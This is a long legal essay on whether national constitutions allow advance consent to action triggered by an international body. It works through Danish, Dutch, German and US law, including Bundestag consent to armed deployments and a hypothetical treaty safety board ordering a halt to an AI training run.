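# Constitutional limits on committing in advance to action triggered by an international body

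## What it means to authorize an emergency action in advance

States often promise in advance to act in an emergency. They have made such promises about soldiers, oil stocks, bailout loans and trade sanctions, and in many of these arrangements an international body decides when to act. But national constitutions usually reserve the main decisions on war, money and legislation for a parliament. States try to reconcile the two through pre-authorization, which is domestic legal consent given now for a defined action later, if a stated condition occurs.

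Suppose that nine countries run a joint AI project under a treaty. They share the cost of one large training run, the long computation that produces a new model, in a data centre in one member country. The treaty sets up a safety board with power to order a halt, as some proposals for AI agreements do. On a Friday night, the board learns from a test result that the model has crossed a limit in the treaty, and it orders every member to stop work. In each capital, a government lawyer has to decide whether the minister may obey now or must wait for a vote in parliament, which does not sit again until Tuesday.

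Delay could matter a good deal, because a parliament that took four months over a bill might vote after the training run had ended. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the testing organization METR on public AI models, that the capabilities that bear on AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

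### The five parts of a pre-authorization

Disputes about a pre-authorization nearly always concern who consented, what the trigger is, who decides whether it has occurred, what action follows, or how the state can withdraw its consent.

Consent can come from a government alone, from parliament by ordinary statute, from parliament by a special majority, or from the voters. Section 19 of the Danish constitution divides treaties between the first two. The Danish government needs parliament's consent to take on an obligation that parliament must help to fulfil, or one that is "otherwise of major importance". Krunke and Baumbach, two Copenhagen law professors writing in 2015, treat this as the rule for normal international cooperation. A promise to pay money would meet the first condition, since parliament votes the budget. A promise to halt a training run might not require any money, and the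 question would then be whether it was of major importance. Consent is called constitutive when the government's act is unlawful without parliament's approval, and briefing a committee does not count as approval. A constitutional requirement that parliament itself take a decision is called a parliamentary reservation, and the German parliament's control over armed deployments is a leading example.

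The trigger is the event or finding that creates a duty, or at least a power, to take the authorized action. In an AI project, a halt trigger would oblige members to stop a training run or a class of runs, and a funding trigger would oblige them to pay money they had promised but not yet paid. A trigger can be as narrow as a score on a named test or as broad as "unacceptable risk". A narrow trigger lets parliament know what it has agreed to, but when capabilities change fast and are hard to measure, a score that marked the danger point when parliament voted may no longer do so when the board applies it. Drafters will want to let the board revise the score, but parliament will then have consented to a trigger it has not seen.

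The triggering body is the organ that decides whether the trigger has occurred. It might be a council of ministers in which every state has a veto, a council that votes by majority, or a panel of experts who take no instructions from governments. A parliament can keep some control over a council. Krunke and Baumbach describe how the Danish government does not vote for a proposal in the Council of the European Union if a majority of parliament's European committee opposes it. The practice has no basis in the constitution, and lawyers disagree over whether it binds the government legally or only politically, but governments respect it. It works because a minister attends the meeting and the committee learns of the proposal early. Parliament could not do the same with an expert board that meets at short notice, because it would have no minister to instruct.

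An authorization to "suspend this run for thirty days" leaves little to decide later, while one to "take all necessary measures" leaves nearly everything about the action undecided. Financial commitments are easier to define than commitments about conduct, because a treaty can state a maximum sum.

Parliament can withdraw its consent in domestic law by repealing the statute that gave it. Withdrawal from the treaty must follow the treaty itself and the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general code on how treaties begin, operate and end. Under Article 54, a state may leave on the treaty's own terms, or at any time if all the parties agree. If the treaty is silent, Article 56 allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and then on at least twelve months' notice. Unless the treaty provides otherwise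 or the parties agree, Article 44 requires a departing state to leave the whole treaty, so a member that objected only to the halt clause would have to quit the project. In Denmark, for example, the government also needs parliament's consent under Section 19 of the constitution to denounce any treaty that parliament approved.

### Three arrangements that resemble it

In a blanket transfer of power, a state gives an international body authority over a field without defining what triggers action or what the action will be. Danish law largely excludes this. Section 20 of Denmark's constitution permits a transfer of powers only "to such an extent as shall be provided by statute", and Krunke and Baumbach explain that the statute must specify those powers. Parliament cannot use the section to transfer all legislative, executive or judicial power, or the power to make further transfers. In its judgment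 on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the Danish Supreme Court held that because the transfer must be specific, Danish courts keep the right to test whether a European act goes beyond it. In an extraordinary case, where the excess is certain enough, they must refuse to apply the act. This is a strong argument for drafting any pre-authorization precisely, because a judge can compare an order with a defined power but has little to compare it with if the power is defined only as "safety".

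A political promise does not include legal consent. Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines a treaty as a written agreement between states "governed by international law", whatever its designation, so a document called a "framework" may be a treaty, while one called a "pact" may not be. If leaders announce at a summit that they will stop training on a board's advice, the announcement gives a minister no new legal power over a data centre and creates no treaty duty for the other members to enforce, even if the leaders are sincere.

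An emergency power of the national executive differs from a pre-authorization chiefly in who decides. The *Constitution of the Kingdom of the Netherlands* (2008) provides for a state of emergency, during which the authorities may depart from listed constitutional provisions, including some basic rights. The two houses of parliament must decide on its duration immediately after the declaration, and a royal decree ends it. Under a pre-authorization, parliament approves a narrower action beforehand, and an international body makes the finding that triggers it. A government that tried to use its emergency powers to obey a halt order would have to show an emergency as national law defines one, and the board's finding would at most be evidence of that.

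### International duty and domestic power

A state's promises abroad may not match its government's powers at home. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith. Under Article 27, a party "may not invoke the provisions of its internal law as justification" for failing to perform. This rule protects the other parties, who cannot be expected to monitor one another's constitutions.

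The one exception, in Article 46, is narrow. A state can escape a treaty on the ground that its consent broke its own law only if the rule it broke was of fundamental importance and concerned competence to conclude treaties, and the violation was manifest. A violation is manifest if it would be objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in accordance with normal practice. Other articles make the exception harder to use. Under Article 7, heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can represent their states in concluding treaties without producing any special authority, so a treaty partner has good reason to trust their signatures. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to object if, once it knows the facts, it behaves as though the treaty were valid.

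In one of the nine project members, the foreign minister gave final consent to the treaty without a vote that the constitution required. Its lawyers can argue Article 46, though two years of sending staff and money while knowing about the defect would probably defeat that argument. In another, parliament approved the treaty properly but never passed a statute that lets a minister order a private operator to switch off its machines. This state cannot rely on Article 46, because its consent was valid and it lacks only the legal power to perform. If the minister does nothing on Friday night, the state breaks the treaty. If the minister gives the order anyway, the operator may well persuade a national court to strike it down. An international tribunal and a national judge could therefore both find against the government over the same weekend, each applying its own law correctly.

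The second case is more troubling for anyone designing a pre-authorization, because a parliament can create it by accident. Negotiators can avoid the breach by writing the domestic condition into the treaty, so that members are obliged to act only as far as their constitutional procedures allow, but they then lose the certainty they wanted from an advance commitment.

### Self-executing treaties and later parliaments

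Some countries partly solve the second state's problem by treating certain treaty provisions, or decisions of treaty bodies, as self-executing, which means that courts apply them as domestic law without a further statute. Countries differ in how far they allow this. Denmark has a dualist system, in which treaties and national law are separate and a treaty needs a domestic act to take effect inside the country. The Netherlands is close to the opposite. Under Articles 93 and 94 of the *Constitution of the Netherlands*, treaty provisions and decisions of international bodies that can apply to everyone are binding once published and take precedence over conflicting national rules.

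Even there, a minister should hesitate on Friday night. The order must be published, and because it is addressed to nine governments, it does not obviously cover everyone. It is also unclear whether an official may act against a private party on the strength of the international measure alone. In a study of the Dutch constitution completed in 2016, the constitutional law professors Besselink and Claes report litigation on a similar question, whether a Dutch authority could derive the power to reclaim subsidies directly from a European Union measure. They also mention a dispute over whether an international technical standard can bind individuals who must pay to read it. A halt trigger that referred to a proprietary test suite would invite the same objection.

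A statute solves the problem of domestic power more reliably, but only while it remains in force. One parliament usually cannot bind the next, because a later statute of equal rank can repeal or override an earlier one. The Dutch faced this difficulty when they joined the Fiscal Compact, a European treaty that called for a balanced-budget rule of "binding force and permanent character". Besselink and Claes point out that the Dutch budget is itself an Act of Parliament, equal in rank to any other, so strictly speaking only a constitutional amendment could have stopped a budget from overriding the rule. The Netherlands nevertheless used an ordinary statute.

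Treaty obligations are harder to escape. If a new majority repeals the statute that authorized the halt, Article 27 still applies, and the state still owes its treaty partners the halt until it leaves the treaty. In a dualist country, the courts will follow the repeal, so only the consequences of breaking a promise to other states restrain the new majority. In the Netherlands, where treaties outrank statutes, a self-executing treaty provision can also override the later Act. The Dutch parliament can therefore bind its successors more tightly by treaty than by legislation, though they remain free to withdraw on the treaty's terms.

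### Clauses that allow a transfer of powers

Several constitutions go further and allow the state to authorize an international body to exercise public power itself. They differ mostly in how much agreement they require before the state can do so.

Germany has the least demanding formal requirements. Article 24(1) of the *Basic Law of the Federal Republic of Germany* (2012) allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organizations by a law and sets no special majority. Dutch practice is nearly as permissive. Article 92 of the Dutch constitution allows the transfer of legislative, executive and judicial powers under a treaty, which an ordinary Act normally suffices to approve. Article 91(3) requires a two-thirds majority in both houses if the treaty conflicts with the constitution, but Besselink and Claes report that governments have read this to mean a direct conflict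 with a specific provision, and that no European Union treaty has ever been approved under this procedure. The Netherlands also approved the treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism (ESM), the euro area's permanent bailout fund, by ordinary Act.

Norway and Denmark have stricter requirements. Under section 115 of the Norwegian constitution, the Storting, Norway's parliament, may consent to a transfer of powers within a functionally limited field by a three-quarters majority, with at least two-thirds of its members present. Section 20 of the Danish constitution requires five-sixths of all members of parliament, which is 150 of 179. If a bill gets only an ordinary majority and the government persists with it, the voters decide in a referendum. Transferring powers that the statute cannot specify requires a constitutional amendment. The Danish parliament must pass the amendment both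 before and after an election, and at least 40% of the whole electorate must then vote for it in a referendum.

A treaty triggers these procedures if it transfers powers, regardless of its political importance. Krunke and Baumbach note with some unease that Danes have voted on a technical patent treaty, while the Lisbon Treaty, which altered the democratic structure of the European Union, required no referendum. A safety board that could itself order the operator of a Danish data centre to stop would be exercising a power of the Danish authorities, so section 20 would very likely apply. If the board could only oblige the Danish government to give that order, the ordinary consent of section 19 would probably be enough. The Norwegian constitution makes this distinction explicitly, since section 115 does not cover organizations whose decisions bind Norway purely under international law.

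Drafters who want to avoid a five-sixths vote therefore have a reason to let the board give orders only to governments. But then a national official has to carry out each order, and needs power under national law to do so.

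## Germany: parliament's consent to armed deployments

In Germany, soldiers can generally be sent on an armed mission abroad only with the consent of the Bundestag, the directly elected house of parliament. This consent is constitutive, meaning that it provides the legal authority for the deployment, and a request for troops from NATO or the United Nations cannot replace it. But Germany belongs to alliances that plan operations jointly, use multinational crews and expect members to respond quickly in a crisis. For three decades, German lawyers and politicians have argued about how early the Bundestag can consent and how much it must know when it does.

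### A rule that the Basic Law does not state

No article of the Basic Law requires parliament to vote on each deployment. Article 24(2) lets the federation join a system of mutual collective security, whose members commit to keeping peace with one another and receive protection in return. Article 59(2) requires parliament to approve the treaty establishing such a system. Under Articles 80a and 115a, the Bundestag determines whether the country is in a state of tension or a state of defence. The text has no rule for missions that fall between these cases, such as peacekeeping or enforcing a no-fly zone in a foreign war.

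The gap began to matter in 1993, when the government approved deployments in Bosnia-Herzegovina and Somalia. The Social Democrats and the liberal FDP, which was part of the governing coalition, challenged the government in court. In its *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994), the Federal Constitutional Court held that the Basic Law permitted such missions, but that the government had to obtain the Bundestag's "prior constitutive approval" for any deployment of armed forces.

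The judges started from Article 24(2). They reasoned that a state that may join a security system may also accept the duties that membership usually brings, including military operations under the system's rules. Article 24(2) did not settle who in Germany had to agree, so they relied on the constitution as a whole, in reasoning that the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008) restates. They read the provisions on defence together, against German constitutional tradition since 1918, and derived a general principle that every armed deployment needs the Bundestag's approval. The tradition began in October 1918, when an amendment to the imperial constitution gave the Reichstag a say over declarations of war. The Weimar constitution then required a statute. On this reading, the German forces are a "parliamentary army", which the constitution does not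 leave to the executive alone.

One objection to this derivation is that, in the same 1994 decision, the judges left foreign policy outside Article 59(2) to the government and refused to extend that article by analogy. If the constitution is read that strictly, deployments it doesn't regulate might also be left to the government. The Court gave its fullest reply in 2008. It reasoned that a deployment puts soldiers' lives at risk and that a limited action can grow into a long conflict or even "an extensive war", so the balance between government and parliament has to change when the country moves from diplomacy to armed force. This is partly an argument about what a sensible constitution would provide, but the governments in the later cases disputed only how far the rule reached.

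Under the 1994 decision, parliament's approval of membership in a security system also covers placing German soldiers in the system's integrated units and taking part in operations under its command, as far as these were envisaged in the founding treaty. Germany may also declare itself bound by an international organization's decisions, which the Federal Constitutional Court regarded as restricting sovereignty without transferring powers under Article 24(1). The treaty can therefore create the international duty and the legal basis for a mission years ahead, but the Bundestag must still vote before the soldiers go.

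### Surveillance flights over Turkey

In February 2003, as a US-led invasion of Iraq approached, Turkey asked its allies for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened. No member had done so before. On 19 February NATO's Defence Planning Committee, in which the German government took part, authorized the alliance's commanders to station Patriot missiles and AWACS aircraft in Turkey. An AWACS plane is an unarmed flying radar station with a range of 400 kilometres or more, and its crew can direct fighters to their targets. Germans made up about a third of the crews and took part in all 105 missions the planes flew over Turkey between 26 February and 17 April.

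Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag on 19 March that these were routine flights and needed no vote. That day NATO's committee approved new rules of engagement, which allowed its forces to attack any aircraft with recognizably hostile intent. The rules took effect on 20 March, as the invasion began. The FDP, by now in opposition, introduced a motion that day calling on the government to ask for the Bundestag's consent, and lost 303 to 274. It then asked the Court for a temporary order, which the judges refused after weighing the consequences. No Iraqi forces violated Turkish airspace, and the crews never had to direct a fight.

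Five years later the judges found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights. Their test is whether the circumstances create a concrete expectation that German soldiers will become involved in armed conflict. A mere possibility is not enough, because it exists wherever soldiers operate. The judges require tangible evidence that the mission may lead to the use of force, which they look for in its purpose, the political and military situation and the troops' powers. The involvement must also be close at hand.

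The judges found that the flights over Turkey met the test. Iraq had threatened every US ally in the region. NATO had increased its surveillance from between eight and ten hours a day to 24, and had given its forces permission to shoot. If Iraq had attacked, the AWACS crews would have passed target data to the missile batteries or guided fighters, so it did not matter that their planes were unarmed. The judges also found it irrelevant that the operation was purely defensive.

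Because of the requirement of closeness, the Bundestag must vote earlier when a military response is more automatic. German soldiers may be part of an integrated military procedure that is hard to reverse or influence politically once it has started. In that case, the Federal Constitutional Court held, the threshold is passed when the procedure begins, and the Bundestag must have consented by then. The judges wanted parliament to decide while it still had a choice, and they warned against letting "facts that have already been created" take the place of its resolution.

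The government had called the flights "alliance routine", but the Court gave the phrase no legal weight. The Court accepted that the government acts for Germany in NATO, that it may help to develop the alliance within the limits of the treaty without a new vote, and that parliament cannot depart from a joint decision afterwards without political damage. It concluded from these points that the Bundestag must keep control over whether German soldiers take part, because it has so little influence over what an alliance decides. The government's freedom to shape alliance policy does not let it choose who makes that decision in Germany.

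Two other holdings make the rule hard to avoid. First, the Court resolves doubts about whether consent is needed in parliament's favour, and it reviews the question fully, without deferring to the government's forecast of whether fighting is likely. Second, the Bundestag's tolerance of a deployment does not count as consent. A majority had voted down the motion to demand a vote and was evidently content to leave the matter to the Chancellor, but a minority group could still enforce the rights of the whole house. Consent in advance therefore requires a resolution of the Bundestag.

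The court may not enforce parliament's right to consent in time to affect a deployment. The planes kept flying after the judges refused a temporary order, and the final judgment came five years after the operation ended.

### Mutual defence clauses

Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all. The Bundestag approved this commitment when Germany joined NATO, and it is the closest German defence policy comes to a standing promise to fight. But each member must take only the action it "deems necessary", and the treaty lets members carry out its provisions through their own constitutional processes. In Germany those processes include a Bundestag vote, because the 2008 judgment requires the Bundestag to approve every deployment "without exception" and expressly covers defensive missions.

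Germany followed the rule the only time NATO invoked Article 5, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Schröder still had to ask the Bundestag to approve a German contribution to the campaign that followed. He tied the request to a vote of confidence, which he won on 16 November with 336 votes, two more than he needed. The European Union's treaties also contain a mutual assistance clause, but in its 2009 judgment on the Lisbon Treaty, the Constitutional Court held that European integration could not displace the Bundestag's right to decide on deployments.

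Germany can station troops abroad without the Bundestag's consent as long as there is no concrete expectation that they will fight. It is stationing a brigade in Lithuania on that basis. Under the 2008 test, the brigade would need consent as a crisis grew, probably before the first shot, and the government would have to seek it when the other side might read the debate itself as a signal. If an attack came without warning, the government would have to rely on the exception for imminent danger.

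### An evacuation that ended before parliament could vote

The leading case on that exception concerns an evacuation from Libya, not an alliance operation. On 24 February 2011, as Libya slid into civil war, two German ministries decided to fly out the staff of German companies from Nafurah, a desert town. The foreign minister telephoned the leaders of the parliamentary groups the following evening. On 26 February two military transport planes, guarded by twenty armed soldiers, took 132 people, 22 of them German, to Crete without incident. The Greens wanted the government to seek parliament's approval afterwards, but it refused, arguing that the mission was humanitarian.

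The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 23 September 2015* (2015) rejected the Greens' application but agreed with them on most points of principle. It held that the consent rule applies to both purely national and alliance missions, including small ones, and that a humanitarian purpose does not exempt a mission. The flight to Nafurah was an armed deployment because the soldiers had orders to defend the evacuees and the aircraft by force in a country at war. Both sides accepted that the danger had been imminent and that the government could act first.

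Under the exception, the government may order a deployment provisionally. It must involve the Bundestag at once if the mission is to continue, and must bring the soldiers home if the Bundestag refuses. Until a refusal, the emergency order has the same legal force as a deployment that parliament approved beforehand, so a refusal does not make the deployment unlawful from the start. The judges gave Germany's ability to defend itself and to act in alliances as a reason for the exception. As the Court reads it, the Basic Law therefore already addresses the complaint that parliaments are too slow for NATO.

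Whether danger was imminent, as the emergency power requires, is a legal question that the Federal Constitutional Court reviews in full, based on the facts the government knew when it decided. The government has discretion only over whether an urgent mission is politically and militarily wise. Legislators cannot enlarge the emergency power by giving ministers more latitude to find an emergency, because the constitution sets its limit. The judges feared that the exception would otherwise become the ordinary route. An alliance therefore could not meet the German test of imminent danger merely by declaring its request urgent. The declaration would be evidence, but it might be rather weak evidence after weeks of consultation, like those over Turkey in 2003.

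The Greens lost because the mission had ended before parliament could have voted, and the judges thought that a vote with no effect on the soldiers would have no legal value. Most academic writers had wanted a vote even then. Instead of seeking a vote, the government must give the Bundestag prompt and full information about the facts, its legal reasons and the outcome, normally in writing and to all members. The Greens had not complained about the information, so the Court did not rule on whether the government had given enough.

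This leaves a gap for very short missions, and the government has some control over how long a mission lasts. The judges noted that members of parliament can still ask questions, hold a debate or, as a last resort, elect a new chancellor. The Court can also examine later whether the emergency was real. None of these checks can stop an evacuation that takes an afternoon, and probably no other check could.

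### What the Parliamentary Participation Act adds

In 1994 the Federal Constitutional Court left the legislature to decide the form and extent of parliament's involvement. The resulting Parliamentary Participation Act entered into force in March 2005, and its definition of a deployment closely follows the 1994 judgment. The Act cannot narrow the constitutional rule. The Court pointed out that a statute may give indications of what "deployment" means, but the binding meaning comes from the Basic Law.

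Section 3 of the Act requires the government to send its request in good time before the deployment begins. The request has to state:

- the mission and the area of operation;
- the legal basis;
- the maximum number of soldiers and their capabilities;
- the planned duration;
- the expected cost and how the government will pay for it.

The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it, so a member who supports the mission but objects to one of its tasks must vote on the request as a whole.

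The Bundesregierung's *Fortsetzung der Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2024) shows how detailed a request for parliament's consent can be. In it, the federal government asked to prolong Germany's part in IRINI, a European Union naval operation off Libya. The government listed thirteen tasks, from watching for illegal oil exports to stopping and searching suspect ships, and set a ceiling of 300 soldiers. It also defined the sea area, which excluded waters within fifteen nautical miles of Malta, and estimated the additional cost at €11.5 million for ten months.

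Section 4 provides a simplified procedure for deployments of minor intensity and importance. The number of soldiers must be small, and the mission must not amount to participation in a war. Typical cases are reconnaissance parties that carry weapons only for self-defence and individual soldiers on exchange with an allied force. The government explains why the mission is minor, and the Bundestag's president circulates the request to all members. The Act treats the request as approved unless a parliamentary group or five percent of members ask for a debate within seven days. The Bundestag can therefore consent without a vote, but only to a particular mission that all members have had the chance to read about.

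Section 5 contains the emergency rule and also allows the government to act before the Bundestag votes in order to rescue people whose lives a public debate would endanger. Even then, the government must inform the Bundestag in a suitable way before and during the mission. Under section 8, the Bundestag can revoke its consent at any time. This right of recall matters in the debate on advance approval because supporters of quicker procedures have often proposed it as a replacement for the earlier vote.

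### Approval kept in stock

In German, a general approval given in advance is called a *Vorratsbeschluss*, literally a "stock resolution". The idea gained supporters after NATO decided in 2002 to create a rapid response force and the European Union began to form battlegroups, units of about 1,500 soldiers meant to reach a crisis within ten days of an EU decision. Members assign troops to these forces for fixed standby periods. If one country supplies the transport aircraft or the field hospital and then cannot get its parliament's consent, the others may be unable to go either. Under a *Vorratsbeschluss*, the Bundestag would consent when Germany assigned the troops, and NATO or the EU would later decide whether to use them.

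The Bundestag has consented to one major operation well before NATO carried it out. On 16 October 1998, it approved German participation in NATO's threatened air operations over Kosovo. Negotiations followed, and the bombing did not begin until 24 March 1999, when German Tornado aircraft took part under the October vote. NATO chose when to begin, but the members of the Bundestag knew the adversary, region, purpose and forces involved when they voted.

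A smaller example dates from 2025, when a Bundestag committee reported on a mandate for a NATO naval operation. The mandate allowed German forces to support IRINI as soon as NATO and the EU agreed to this. Parliament had consented to the task before the condition was met, but it knew both operations and had approved German participation in each.

A general approval for troops on standby would go much further, since members would not know which crisis they were voting on. The best legal argument for it starts from the 1994 headnotes, which required prior consent only "in principle" and allowed the legislature to work out the form and extent of parliament's involvement. A vote taken a year early is still prior consent, given by the right body. Supporters can also rely on the 2008 judgment, in which the Court insisted that parliament decide before integrated procedures become irreversible. If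 a force must leave within days, the assignment of troops may be parliament's last chance to decide without haste, and members could still use the right of recall if they disliked the eventual mission.

Article 80a(3) of the Basic Law offers some further support. Certain defence statutes, on matters such as civil protection and the supply of essential goods, normally take effect only after the Bundestag has determined that the country is in a state of tension or has specifically approved their use. Under Article 80a(3), they may also take effect on a decision that an international body makes under an alliance treaty, if the federal government agrees. The Bundestag can then have the measures lifted by a majority of its members. The constitution thus contains a pre-authorization with an outside trigger and a right of recall. But opponents can also cite Article 80a(3), because the drafters wrote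 an explicit clause allowing an alliance to trigger consequences inside Germany and none for sending troops abroad.

The case against general approvals is stronger, mainly because of how the Court defines what parliament consents to. The 2008 judgment divides responsibility between parliament's approval of the treaty and its decision on the "concrete deployment". A vote on a standby force would fall between the two. It would establish that a certain battalion was available, but the purpose, the opponent and the rules of engagement would still be unknown, and judges examine these to decide whether soldiers face armed conflict. A request for such a vote could not easily satisfy section 3 of the Act either. The Bundestag could amend the Act, but that would not change the constitutional requirement behind it.

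Parliament's right to recall troops does not make up for a lack of prior involvement. The Federal Constitutional Court said that involving parliament beforehand damages Germany's position in its alliances less than a later withdrawal, because by then the allies will have built the operation around the German contribution. Parliament will therefore hesitate to recall the troops. The judges compared its position to that of a parliament asked to ratify a treaty the government has already negotiated. The government can already act first in a true emergency, which undermines the argument that requiring prior consent would be too slow.

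The Court has never considered a stock approval, so the exact limit is uncertain. Approving a described operation that awaits only NATO's final decision is very probably lawful, as the Kosovo vote suggests. Approving any mission of a standby force, anywhere and for any purpose, would very probably be unlawful. Approvals for a narrow class of missions are harder to judge. For instance, parliament might approve the evacuation of European citizens by a named unit, with a limit on troop numbers, during a six-month standby period. Members would know the purpose and the general risks, but not the country. The Court tends to resolve doubts in parliament's favour, which would count against such an approval, but it might uphold one that was well drafted.

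### The Rühe commission

In 2012 two Christian Democratic members of the Bundestag, Andreas Schockenhoff and Roderich Kiesewetter, proposed that parliament give general approval once a year to German contributions to integrated European forces, while keeping a right of recall. The next coalition, of Christian and Social Democrats, did not adopt the plan. In 2014 it had the Bundestag set up a commission under Volker Rühe, a former defence minister, to examine how to secure parliament's rights as the allies pooled more of their forces. The Greens and the Left refused to take part because they suspected the purpose was to weaken those rights.

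In its June 2015 report, the commission kept the requirement of consent for each armed deployment and did not recommend advance ("stock") approvals. It proposed that the government report to the Bundestag every year on the multinational structures in which allies depend on German soldiers, such as the AWACS fleet and the shared headquarters, and that the Bundestag debate the report. Members would remain legally free to refuse a later request, but a refusal would be politically harder to explain because they would have discussed the allies' dependence on Germany before any crisis. Allies may find some value in this political commitment, since they have more reason to fear an unprepared parliament than a hostile one, but foreign planners could not treat it as a guarantee.

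The commission also wanted to clarify which activities need no consent. It proposed that soldiers serving in the permanent headquarters of NATO or the EU would generally not need a mandate, unless they worked in the area of an armed conflict or directed the use of weapons. The proposal addresses the difficulty that a German officer at an allied headquarters may help run a war that Germany has not joined. But because "deployment" is a constitutional term, a statutory list could guide the Court but not bind it.

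In January 2016 the coalition introduced a bill based on the report, but it lapsed when the parliamentary term ended in 2017. The Act of 2005 therefore remained in force, and governments kept asking the Bundestag for consent to each mission.

### The IRINI mandate after the UN resolution lapsed

German mandates often remain valid only while an outside decision is in force. Under the December 2024 motion on IRINI, German forces could serve only while the listed legal bases, the operation's foundation in the relevant UN Security Council resolutions, and the Bundestag's constitutive consent all remained in place, and until 30 November 2025 at the latest. The Bundesregierung's *Fortsetzung der Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2022), a motion on NATO's naval operation Sea Guardian, required both a decision of the North Atlantic Council and the Bundestag's consent to be in place.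 Such terms let an international body end a German mission by ending or withholding its own decision, but do not let it start one.

The Security Council's authorization for IRINI to inspect suspect ships on the high seas lapsed in 2026. It came from Resolution 2292, which the Council had to keep renewing, and it supported IRINI's main task of helping to enforce the UN arms embargo on Libya. The German mandate in force at the time ran to 30 November 2026. The Bundestag's *Fortsetzung der Beteiligung bewaffneter deutscher Streitkräfte* (2025) lists stopping, searching and diverting suspect ships among the mandate's tasks, and includes the relevant UN resolutions in its legal bases.

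The UN authority expired on 25 May. According to the Libya Security Monitor's *Operation IRINI continues after UN mandate expires without extension request from EU* (2026), nobody had asked the Council to renew it, and Greece and France, which drafted the resolution in 2016, appear to have chosen not to. EU officials had discussed separating IRINI from any UN mandate, partly to prevent Russian interference. The EU's decision authorized the operation until 31 March 2027, so the ships and aircraft stayed.

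When the resolution lapsed, the German government immediately stopped its part in the operation's "executive" task, while the other tasks continued, according to the Bundesregierung's *Umsetzung des VN-Waffenembargos gegen Libyen, Zusammenarbeit mit libyschen Sicherheitsakteuren* (2026), a written answer to the Greens. The government could do this without a Bundestag vote because the Bundestag's consent permits a deployment but does not require one.

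EU officials had proposed regrouping IRINI's work around maritime security, stability in Libya and partnerships in the Mediterranean. The German government said it would wait for the EU's decision on these new tasks, then seek changes to the Bundestag's mandate on that basis. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will IRINI-Mandat anpassen* (2026) made this plan public in September. The government did not suggest that an EU decision could enlarge the German mandate by itself, although the Bundestag had approved German participation in the operation every year since 2020.

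On 12 November, after a debate scheduled to last half an hour (Hausding, 2026, *Bundeswehreinsatz zur Überwachung des Libyen-Embargos*), the Bundestag approved the new mandate by 314 votes to 270, with three abstentions. The vote record in abgeordnetenwatch's *Bundeswehr soll Einsatz im Mittelmeer (EUNAVFOR MED IRINI) verlängern* shows that the ceiling stays at 300 soldiers and that the mandate runs to the end of November 2027. The mission is now also to act against the "shadow fleet", ships used to evade international sanctions. Only one Green member voted in favour, whereas the Greens had abstained in committee a year earlier. Because the old mandate was about to expire, the government could include the new tasks in the yearly renewal. If the EU had wanted German ships to take on those tasks in January, the government would have needed a separate vote.

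## United States: promising troops to the United Nations and NATO

The US Constitution expressly divides power over military force between Congress and the President, whereas German judges had to infer parliament's say over troops from their constitution as a whole. Congress has the power to declare war and to raise and pay for armies, while the President commands the forces and must take care that the laws are "faithfully executed". The President also makes treaties, with the consent of two-thirds of the Senate. The House of Representatives shares the war power but has no vote on treaties, so a treaty could promise troops without the House's approval.

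Nearly everyone accepts that the President may repel a sudden attack without asking Congress. Lawyers disagree about most uses of force between that and a full-scale war. Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that the founders gave Congress exclusive authority to declare war and that presidents have usurped it. On that view, a promise of troops needs Congress's consent. Turner (1996), in *Truman, Korea, and the Constitution*, reads the power to declare war narrowly, as covering only wars of aggression, which would mean a President could keep many such promises without Congress.

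### The League of Nations and Article X

In 1919 President Woodrow Wilson asked the Senate to approve the Treaty of Versailles, which contained the Covenant of the League of Nations. Article X committed members to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence. If a member was attacked, the League's Council would advise on how to meet this obligation.

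Henry Cabot Lodge, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, objected to promising this in advance. His reservation refused any obligation to use American forces "unless in any particular case" Congress provided for it. Wilson replied that the Council had to be unanimous, so the United States could block its advice, and that the obligation was moral rather than legal. The veto was a weak answer, because a delegate under the President's instructions would cast it, and Article X bound members whatever the Council advised. Calling the obligation moral didn't help much either, because Congress still lost its choice if the obligation bound the country, and Lodge's reservation removed no commitment if it did not.

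Wilson told Democrats to vote against the treaty with Lodge's reservations, and it failed in November 1919 by 39 votes to 55. A version without reservations failed the same day, and a last attempt in March 1920 fell seven votes short of two-thirds. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, lists senators' fears for Congress's war power among the reasons the treaty failed.

### Section 6 of the UN Participation Act

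The 1945 United Nations Charter addressed the problem by splitting the promise into two steps. In Article 43, members undertake to make armed forces available to the Security Council "on its call", but only under special agreements that each state must ratify by its own constitutional processes. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2, after President Harry Truman assured senators by telegram that he would ask Congress for legislation to approve any such agreement.

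Section 6 of the UN Participation Act, which Congress passed that December, sets out the American procedure. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, it has the President negotiate an agreement with the Security Council on the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and facilities such as rights of passage. Congress then approves the agreement by an act or joint resolution, which requires the House's consent as well as the Senate's, but only by ordinary majorities. After that, if the Council calls for the forces for military action under Article 42 of the Charter, the President can supply them without going back to Congress. The section does not authorize the President to supply more than the agreement provides.

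Congress would thus have consented without knowing the enemy, the place or the cause. The trigger was as broad as "international peace and security". Congress would have controlled only the size of the force, which might have been large. John Foster Dulles, an adviser on the Charter and later secretary of state, told senators that the American contingent might be half of the Air Force or half of the Navy.

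The United States also had a veto in the Security Council, so it could block any call for troops. But its delegate votes as the President directs, so section 6 would have moved the decision from Congress to the President more than to the United Nations. Senator Robert Taft, a Republican who voted against the Act, thought the decisive moment was the delegate's vote, after which the country was bound in law and honour to send the troops. He complained that the bill gave one man "unlimited power to act against any nation". His objection resembles the non-delegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give away its legislative power.

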